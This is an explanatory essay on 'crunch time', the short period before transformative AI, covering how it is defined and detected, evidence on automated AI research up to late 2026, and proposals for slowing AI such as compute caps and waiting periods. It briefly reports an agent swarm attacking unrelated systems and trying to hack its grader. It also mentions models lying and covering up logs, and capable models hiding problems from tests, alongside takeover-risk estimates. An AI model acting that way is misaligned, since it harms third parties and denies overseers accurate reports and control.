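# Crunch time: the short period before transformative AI and the case for slowing down then

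## What crunch time means and how anyone would know it had begun

In discussions of AI risk, crunch time is a short period just before transformative AI in which decisions and safety work may be unusually important. The phrase ordinarily means the last stretch before a deadline or an exam. Its specialised use developed on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. People there use it to discuss when society should slow AI development if it can do so only for a while, or when a funder should spend a limited budget for safety research.

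Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An alignment tax is the extra money or time a developer spends to make a particular model safe. How large a tax it can accept depends partly on its lead time, the number of months by which one developer (or country) is ahead of the next. A developer with a five-month lead can spend three months on safety and still be first. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Each improvement can then speed up the next, and some writers expect an "intelligence explosion", rapid progress from there to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

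### From an era to a single year

The wide sense of "crunch time", which describes the present period of history, came first. In January 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, answered readers' questions on video. One reader asked whether intelligent people could justify any occupation besides working on advanced AI or earning money to fund that work, and mentioned Beethoven and science fiction. According to *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, Yudkowsky replied that the present was "crunch time for the entire human species" and compared it to the hour before a final exam. It might last a decade or 30 years, Yudkowsky said, and a person might not be able to feel the urgency for more than an hour at a time. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still uses the term this way in the title of a newsletter on AI, Crunch Time for Humanity.

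In 2021, Eli Tyre, a LessWrong writer, wanted to know how alignment researchers should prepare for the period when most of the important work might get done. Tyre called this period "final crunch time" and defined it as the last few months to few years, while taking plain "crunch time" to mean this century. Tyre later regretted the wording because readers dropped "final" and so missed Yudkowsky's point that the studying should already be under way. "AI endgame" was a possible replacement, but Tyre thought it suggested the closing moves of a grand strategy, whereas "crunch time" better conveyed the scramble for a solution that just about works. One reader replied that if 2010 was crunch time, final crunch time had already arrived.

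Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI strategy researcher, called the term "crunch time" ambiguous in 2023 and settled on using it for periods with strategic clarity, open windows of opportunity, and powerful models. These properties are also Stein-Perlman's reasons for thinking extra time is most valuable then. Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) describes crunch time as the time near "critical systems" but before anyone deploys them. A critical system would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned or, if aligned, could carry out a pivotal act, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. Stein-Perlman thought this period had not begun and expected AI systems with near-dangerous capabilities to give about a year's notice. One reader responded by asking for criteria that would mark the start. Another disagreed, saying crunch time was already here, "doubly so post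 GPT-4", and asked which predictors of it had not yet appeared.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, says crunch time begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, which someone could in principle observe. It ends with superintelligence that nobody can control. During that period, ten or more years of ordinary progress might fit into a year or two, or even six months. Cotra gave this definition in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the window as "perhaps a year or less".

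A hypothetical timeline shows how much these definitions differ. By July 2027, powerful models exist, strategists broadly agree on what is coming, and governments are ready to act. In January 2028, one company's AI research starts to run almost without people. The company finishes training a critical system that October, then deploys it and loses control of it in December.

| Usage | What marks the period | Dates in the example |
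|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The present era of human history | 2010 or earlier to December 2028 |
| Tyre, "final crunch time" | The last few months to few years | A start anywhere from about 2025 to mid-2028, then to December 2028 |
| Stein-Perlman, three properties | Clarity, open windows and powerful models | July 2027 to December 2028 |
| Stein-Perlman, critical systems | Time near a critical system, before deployment | Roughly autumn 2028 |
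| Cotra | From automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence | January to December 2028 |

A funder who saves money "for crunch time" would start spending it in a different year under almost every definition in the table. Tyre's definition is also hard to apply because it counts back from an end that hasn't happened yet, so no one can be certain when crunch time began until it is over. Under Cotra's definition, crunch time starts with an event inside a company.

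### Decisions along a timeline

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (Rose Hadshar, 2023) describes crunch time in terms of the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out, rather than dates. A reader of the post gave examples, including the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an engineer's choice of training objective, and a company's choice to publish a result or keep it secret. Some decisions have larger effects than others, and some are easier to influence. If every decision is weighted by both factors and placed on a timeline, crunch time is a period where the weight is concentrated.

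Hadshar sketched curves and gave no formula, but made-up numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose the decisions still to come have a total weight of 100. If 60 units fall in 2028, that year is crunch time, but if five fall in each of the next twenty years, there is no crunch time. Past decisions have no weight because nobody can influence them, so the curve changes as time passes. It also depends on who is asking, since someone two steps from the US president can influence decisions that an engineer cannot, and vice versa.

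There may be no single peak of influence still to come. The most important decisions may already have been made. People may gradually lose power to AI systems, so that each year matters a little less than the one before. Or there may be several peaks, in which case anyone who uses all their resources on the first will have none left for the next.

Even a real peak could be hard to plan for. If it lasts a day, people can use only the plans they have already written, whereas five years would give them time to hire and train a team. Preparing for one actor to make one choice is also different from preparing for thousands of people to make thousands of choices. The peak may come at a different time for officials in Washington than for staff at AI companies. Hadshar doubted that individuals' curves would diverge wildly, but thought the term "crunch time" might work better when applied to one field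 at a time.

These objections mostly ask for more careful wording about whose crunch time is meant, how long it lasts and how many there are. The worry about recognition is more serious. Hadshar contrasted a world where an observer's probability that crunch time has begun leaps from 5% to 65% with one where it hovers at 48% indefinitely. In the second world, nobody ever gets a signal to act on. The key facts may be known only inside one company, incentives may distort what people believe, and people with different information may go on disagreeing. A crunch time that one laboratory knows about also differs greatly from one that most of the world knows about. Stein-Perlman likewise observed in *Slowing AI* (2023) that many of the differences between late time and early time depend on whether the people involved realise that the end is near.

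Hadshar's reasons for keeping the concept of crunch time all depend on people recognizing when it has begun. The term can signal that it is time to switch from building skills and influence to acting for direct effect. It can convey a lot of information in two words (these fifteen things have happened, so those fifty may soon follow). It can also help many people coordinate, which would be very valuable in some scenarios. But Hadshar knew of no work on which concrete signs should mark its start.

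### Signs to watch for

Cotra's proposals for what AI companies should disclose partly fill that gap. Companies already publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but she would prefer that they report their highest internal score every three months, because a company could use a strong unreleased model to speed up its own research. She doubts, however, that benchmarks alone will make anyone sound an alarm. Scores on a given test climb and then flatten near the top, and researchers write a harder test. Even perfect scores on the tests of late 2025 would not have persuaded her that a model could take over the world.

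A more telling sign is how much work AI does without human involvement. Several chief executives have boasted about the percentage of their code that AI writes. Cotra asks for the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, and for some measure of how much higher-level authority AI systems hold in practice. She reasons that research can only go so fast if people must still manage and approve everything. She also asks for staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and the results of any internal randomised trials. Trials can contradict benchmarks. An earlier one by METR found that AI tools slowed software developers down, though Cotra did not expect that to last. She also wants companies to report their most worrying incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

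The sign she trusts most is observed productivity. If a company sees itself making discoveries faster than before, she calls that "a very late but also very clear signal".

Companies have reasons to withhold such numbers, because a fast rate of discovery attracts imitators and a slow one worries investors. Reporting confidentially to a government office would ease the problem, but Cotra is sceptical that 10 or even 50 officials could interpret the evidence quickly and then get people to listen. She pictures an alarm as a society-wide conversation in which known sceptics look at the data and some publicly change their minds.

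### The evidence in late 2026

Outsiders now have some of this information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's measure is similar to Cotra's measure of delegated authority. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

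The best evidence on productivity is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The evaluators guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

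So Cotra's clear signal has turned out rather blurry. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, which is close to the conflict she had predicted. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears directly on Hadshar's worry. It endorsed Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, so if the models had crossed that threshold, the public heard about it almost four months later, and only as a possibility.

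Capability tests give a steadier trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

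Most of the tasks behind that trend have checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends on this kind of judgement, so people could still have a good deal of work to do when models have a 27-hour horizon.

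Forecasters draw very different conclusions. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029. Their separate extrapolations all give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single influence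 on the forecast and several of the other inputs are company figures or staff self-reports.

In a debate on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. An explosion requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces still better models. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of that loop, but experiments could still run short of computing power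 later.

Crunch time by Yudkowsky's definition has been running since at least 2010, and none of this evidence could change that. Tyre's final stretch has begun if Lifland and colleagues are right, and probably starts in the 2030s if Erdil's median is right. Stein-Perlman's three properties hold to different degrees. Powerful models clearly exist, but strategic clarity is hard to find when informed people disagree by a decade and much of the best evidence is secret. The low risk from July's models counts against being near critical systems, though a company may have crossed a warning threshold, which is the sort of advance notice Stein-Perlman expected.

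On the public evidence, crunch time as Cotra defines it has not started. A company whose AI leads about a quarter of its research, under supervision, is still far from almost full automation. Lifland and colleagues' forecast would put the start in 2027. If Davidson's bottleneck appears, the period could start next year and still last much longer than twelve months.

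## Why extra time might be worth more near the end than now

Anyone who could delay AI by only a few months would have to choose when to add them. Stein-Perlman argued in 2023 that the months just before dangerous AI are worth the most. He listed what people would do with more time, then asked which of those things would go better if done near the end.

### What people would do with the time

*Slowing AI* lists several uses for extra time, starting with technical safety research. Strategy and governance researchers could work out what companies and governments should do, and governments could carry out their part. A developer could accept the alignment tax on a particular model. People in AI companies, government and the wider machine learning field could form more accurate views of AI and act on them. The safety field could also recruit, raise money and gain influence.

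Technical results are useful more or less directly, but governance research achieves nothing until somebody acts on it. Stein-Perlman thought government action was "not obviously good", though positive in expectation. Time spent on the alignment tax differs from the other uses because the model has to exist first. Nobody in 2023 could retrain a 2028 model, so early time helps here only if it leads to more time later.

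But extra time also gives people longer to misuse the AI that already exists, and it prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as war between great powers, that powerful AI might help to reduce. Stein-Perlman counted both against slowing. Misuse is presumably worse when the available models are stronger, so an extra month near the end may do both more harm and more good than an earlier one.

### What changes near the end

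Stein-Perlman's case rests on the three properties he uses to define crunch time: strategic clarity, open windows of opportunity and powerful models.

Strategic clarity mainly helps researchers choose what to work on. In 2014 a safety researcher had to guess whether dangerous AI would be a game-playing agent, a simulated brain or something nobody had thought of. Once researchers know the likely design, they can drop projects that only make sense for other designs. Stein-Perlman expected strategy and governance research to benefit much more from clarity than from the powerful models.

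Windows of opportunity matter most for government action and for gaining influence. A legislature that ignores a bill for years might pass it in the month after an accident. Stein-Perlman expected new openings and resources to appear in crunch time and thought people could plan for some of them. But an added month is only worth more here if the window stays open, and public attention to an accident might fade before the month is over.

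Powerful models let technical researchers experiment on something close to the dangerous system. They also make it easier to demonstrate risks to sceptics, which helps change attitudes, and they give developers a model on which to do the extra work that safety requires. The models might also do some of the research. But a slowdown has to leave safety researchers free to use them. Stein-Perlman warned that slowing AI loses much of its point if it slows alignment research by the same amount, although governments and developers would still have longer to act.

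If time with powerful models is so valuable, building them sooner seems good. Stein-Perlman accepted that this would be true, at least on the face of it, if having more capable models today did not bring transformative AI closer. He thought it generally does. Building powerful models sooner to gain time to study them therefore also loses some of that time.

Stein-Perlman hedged all of this heavily, calling the size of the benefit uncertain and dependent on the goal. More people will be trying to influence AI by then, so safety advocates may have a smaller share of the total influence even if there are more of them. The world may also look much crazier and change much faster, which would make strategic clarity harder to achieve.

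The value of extra time near the end also depends heavily on people knowing that the end is near. Suppose a company is months from a critical system but thinks it has years. Its managers see no reason to accept a large alignment tax, and officials have no reason to hurry a law through. Researchers still have strong models to study, but the other two advantages mostly disappear. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be sure. He concludes that people should plan a portfolio of work across many possible dates. On that view, it would be unwise to save everything for a period that people might not recognise.

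### Where the factor of ten comes from

Ord (2014) made a similar case for late work nine years before Stein-Perlman. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares looking ahead in time to being nearsighted. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different risk mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. That person could have chosen better by waiting. A survey Ord cited put the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so people choosing research in 2014 had to predict what would matter 25 to 35 years later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

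Ord thought other kinds of work could be ten times more valuable if done early. These include acquiring skills or political influence, recruiting people, and correcting the direction of a whole field, which benefits everyone who joins later. He suggested that one early hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. He advised building general resources first and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility or attracts people to it.

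The Effective Altruism Forum, which published the essay, brought it back in January 2026 and asked readers whether the community had divided its effort well since it first appeared. The few who replied mostly wanted more growth and less research, which mildly supports Ord. One wrote that the community was still short of the talent and power that big problems demand. An objection from 2014 still seems logically sound to me, or at least hard to dismiss: a movement needs real work to gather around, and people who only talk about research will attract others who like talking about it.

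In 2022, Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, urged people to take slowing AI seriously. One reader replied with the same factor of ten, guessing that an extra year with fairly advanced AI would be worth "say, maybe 10x" a year with the AI of the time, because researchers could test their ideas properly and would know which systems mattered. If that guess were right, two extra months near the end would be worth twenty early on, so a policy that added those two months would be better than one that delayed AI by a year and a half today.

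Neither figure of ten came from a calculation, and the two measure different things. Ord asked when to spend an hour of work if the timeline is fixed. Grace's reader asked where to add a year to the timeline, and considered only the safety field's progress. The difference matters because a year added early gives the field more time to grow, so it is larger when crunch time arrives.

As a made-up example, suppose a year of safety research is worth 1 unit now and 10 units during crunch time, the field and its output grow by 20% a year, and crunch time lasts one year. An extra year now adds 1 unit and makes the field 20% larger in crunch time, which adds another 2. That total of 3 is still well below the 10 units from an extra year of crunch time. If crunch time lasts two years, the larger field adds 4 units instead of 2, so an extra year now is worth 5. The longer crunch time would last anyway,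 the weaker the case for adding time only then.

### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Some work has to be done in sequence, as when builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord called this serial depth and gave it as a reason to begin some research early. He was least certain of this reason, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

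Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, thinks the lead is far longer. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four lines of work that each take 25 years from start to finish. If the AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Speeding AI up by two years would then make success impossible, even if whoever did it also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work in exchange.

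Soares was responding to researchers who advance AI capabilities now and promise to pause just before transformative AI, when they expect to have a real system to study and many more people willing to study it. He granted, for the sake of argument, that they would have plenty of researcher-years by then, but he expected a handful of calendar years at best, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, secrets leak, and excited people persuade themselves to continue. A large team can divide the work of observing how a model behaves, but finding the right concepts may be more like inventing general relativity. Soares suspected that a field sometimes needs a new generation, trained on the old ideas but not attached to them, before it can move on.

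Suppose a line of research needs 24 months of steps that must be done in order, and crunch time lasts 12 months. Extending crunch time by two months still isn't enough for a team that starts when it begins, however valuable those months are for other purposes. A team that starts ten months earlier would finish with the extension.

Once a project like this is under way, an extra month allows one more month of steps whether it is added in 2026 or just before the end, provided the steps do not depend on better models, so the multiplier is one. Soares's objection therefore shows that the tenfold figure cannot apply to all safety research, but not that early time is worth more than late time. It also shows that giving up a lot of early time for a little late time could be a terrible trade if the serial part is what holds everything up.

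People disagree about how much of alignment is serial. One reader of the note pointed out that Soares's examples come almost entirely from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineers, the reader argued, can divide up their work, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. Another reader replied that nobody yet knows how to align a powerful AI even in principle, so there is no well-specified engineering problem to divide up. A third thought a rough "craft" of alignment might be enough for roughly human-level AI, even without a complete theory.

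Grace's reader had anticipated the objection too. The reader wrote that scientists do need time to replace bad theories, but they also need a great deal of evidence, which comes from advanced systems, so even theoretical work would go faster near the end. The reader admitted to a "very spotty" knowledge of the history of science, and general relativity fits the claim poorly, since Einstein developed it with rather little new experimental evidence.

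Readers of Soares's note also disagreed about whether the late period is worth lengthening at all. One guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding the basic shape of the coming AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Another expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, which would make that interval negative. In that case, people would never gain strategic clarity, and one of Stein-Perlman's three reasons for valuing late time would not apply.

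The question is still open. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 post, asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be done in parallel, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause that might have to last more than ten years. If alignment does need that long, an extra year of crunch time would be welcome but would hardly change the outcome.

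Institutional work also has steps that depend on earlier ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some useful coordination is legally difficult and will need government support. Companies that first ask for that support in the middle of crunch time could spend much of the period waiting for it. International agreements take even longer, and one of Stein-Perlman's readers observed that negotiators have an incentive to stall in the hope of better terms. The value of the time when governments are most willing to act depends largely on what people have drafted beforehand.

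### Whether today's models are worth slowing down to study

The value of extra time near the end also depends largely on the assumption that alignment research goes much better with newer models. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* opposed a pause partly because it would restrict the models on which researchers could test their ideas. A critic replied that several people had already questioned the need for larger models.

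One example from the discussion of Soares's note partly supports the assumption. Researchers can interpret most of the patterns that a deep network learns to detect from a large collection of photographs, but they cannot make sense of those learned by a small, shallow network trained to read handwritten digits. Evidently, some facts about AI systems cannot be discovered until the systems are good enough. This shows that there are thresholds, which is a weaker claim than that each new generation makes safety research several times more productive.

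In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what the extra time was for. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

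*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes four uses Amodei had in mind for the time. The first is operational excellence, which covers monitoring, sandboxing (running a model where it cannot reach outside systems) and cleaning up faulty training environments and data. The second is alignment, which means training models to behave well. The third is interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, which Amodei likens to a brain scan. The fourth is testing and evaluation. Developers need a wider range of tests because more capable models get better at looking aligned while hiding real problems.

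Amodei's main evidence that there is now something to study is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. If the models of 2023 were as limited as Amodei says, researchers could not have observed this behavior then, even with extra time.

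The incident supports the claim that current models show new and dangerous behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly researchers can turn such behaviour into reliable safety methods, or of whether those methods would work on a stronger swarm. Amodei says he believes "an extra year or two" would be valuable, but supporting a multiplier like ten would require comparing how much safety researchers learn per month from older and newer models, which a single incident can't show. His remark about tests even counts against such a multiplier, because if stronger models are better at hiding their problems, there is more to discover in them but each discovery is harder to make.

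Amodei also dismisses the value of extra time in 2023 too broadly, though he may be right that researchers could have learned little about deception from that year's models. Without needing a model capable of deception, researchers could have worked on theory, and governments could have trained evaluators or settled the legal questions that now stand in the way of his own proposal.

An extra year or two seems most likely to help with operational excellence. Better monitoring and sandboxing are engineering tasks, and a company can put more engineers on them. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including how carefully they train it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains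 that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disputes how much time is needed. Lifland and the AI Futures Project do not think researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety work. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

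Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how low the risk should be. In a hypothetical example, if a year of careful work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8%, Amodei could fairly say that it had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland could fairly say that 8% is still far from very small. The rest of the disagreement is the old argument about how much serial time the work needs. Amodei's year or two would help a lot if the remaining work is mostly engineering and experiments on existing models, but Lifland's "many years" is the safer guess if it includes a theory that nobody has yet worked out.

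## How the period could be lengthened, and the case for slowing earlier

A company can slow down near the end only if it still has a lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it spends two of those months on safety work now, it will have four left for crunch time unless it pulls ahead again. Stein-Perlman accepted this in *Slowing AI*, but argued that in most other cases slowing now doesn't use up the chance to slow later. For example, a country that adopts a policy to slow dangerous AI today becomes more likely to have a similar policy in five years.

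Rules that slow only the leading companies can also shrink their lead. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) would let other companies catch up, so the leaders would have less room to slow down during crunch time. More expensive computing power would slow all companies about equally. Keeping research ideas from spreading would slow the followers most, which would lengthen the lead. Stein-Perlman therefore thought an agreement among the leading companies to slow down would be excellent during crunch time but bad in 2023, when it might have let less careful companies overtake them.

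Today's leads are short. Amodei says the top US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The US lead over China may not shrink by a full month for every month of slowing, though. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones and steal American algorithms. Slower progress in the US would leave them less to copy. If China's progress came mostly from such copying and theft, slowing early would barely reduce the lead.

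### Plans for ten years or for none

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they would give safety researchers.

| Plan | What it assumes | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years |
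| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company cares, but the institution mostly doesn't | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None |

Greenblatt guesses that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

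The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which Greenblatt co-authored, turns Plan A into a scenario. In it, the US and Chinese governments act decisively, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. This deliberately removes the leaders' advantage, because the agreement between the governments is supposed to provide the time that a lead would otherwise have to provide.

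A company following Plan C has to decide when to use its lead of a few months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft on this by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, which assumes a lead of 1–12 months and managers willing to slow down for several of them. The company keeps making its AI more capable until it could take over both AI research and safety research if it were aligned. The company then stops making models generally more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy, saving some because the AI systems that take over will also need time.

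Greenblatt and Larsen choose such a late point because more capable AI can do more of the safety work. They would stop earlier if the company had a large lead, or if its security was so poor that going faster mostly helped China. Another natural place to stop is just before models become smart enough that the company might lose control of them. But they think a company with so little time should probably accept some of that risk, because stopping later leaves more time to make the final handover safe. Even with this plan, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", and they expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends.

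### Ways to slow down

A government could name a warning sign in advance, such as a model passing a test of dangerous capabilities, and require companies to stop improving their models when it occurs. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a temporary pause, as a stopgap until better rules are ready, by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. An inspector could check this fairly easily.

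It is hard to choose when to slow down. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* describes a critical window of capabilities in which work to reduce risk achieves the most. During a pause before the window, safety work is less useful and nobody learns more about where the window is. The essay adds that pausing and restarting too early might even shorten the time inside the window. It recommends adjustable measures, such as a cap that rises at a rate officials can change.

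Cotra similarly would spread one year's worth of progress over ten years or more, and would rather have slow progress throughout than a pause followed by a jump. People could then study each new level of capability before the next arrived. A gradual slowdown also doesn't require anyone to pick the right month to pause, but somebody has to maintain it for much longer than a pause.

One way to slow AI progress gradually is to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job on its chips and record whether it helps improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay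 the intelligence explosion by a year. Companies could use the remaining chips to serve customers and do safety research.

Some jobs are hard to classify, since an experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. To deal with this, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. That leaves at most 5% for secret research. Publication discourages companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, because competitors would get the results too.

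*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on research computing, with a progressive tax below it. A cap on individual training runs would also guard against cheating.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect limits on computing power to slow AI progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. If AI can find large improvements without many more chips, such limits would slow progress less than the model predicts.

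A waiting period restricts how companies use a finished model without limiting computing power. Amodei included one, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, in the outline of AI legislation he published on 30 November 2026. As Lifland quotes it, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The limit is meant to keep models from building their successors, and those successors from building theirs, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. The outline also includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies with roughly the access of employees, and pacing of frontier AI more generally.

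annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. A developer saves a version of the model and sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies that exact version. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait starts at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear in swarms of agents or during very long tasks, take longer to find. The developer may go on training in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and unused research ideas would pile up until the wait was over.

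The August proposals contain a much stricter version, in which companies can use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They also describe a direct limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, as judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system but admit that it needs more preparation and depends on subjective estimates. The example limit is rather generous, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

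### How much time these measures would gain

Anthropic is starting with a shorter wait, holding its most advanced models for 14 days before using them to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

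Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of these measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, shown in the last column.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
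| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

A 14-day wait gains more time than a six-week pretraining delay because the wait applies to every new model, while the delay happens only once. Anthropic also continues its other research during the delay, so by January it will have better methods to use in the run and can make up most of the lost time.

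As a simplified example, suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one. They lose 2.8 days per wait, or 14 days over five models. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days per wait. The delays therefore grow as AI takes over more of the research, and a 60-day wait delays each new model by less than 60 days.

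Lifland calls some of the assumptions generous. The longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and the 14-day figures assume the wait stays in force throughout the explosion. All the figures are medians of wide distributions.

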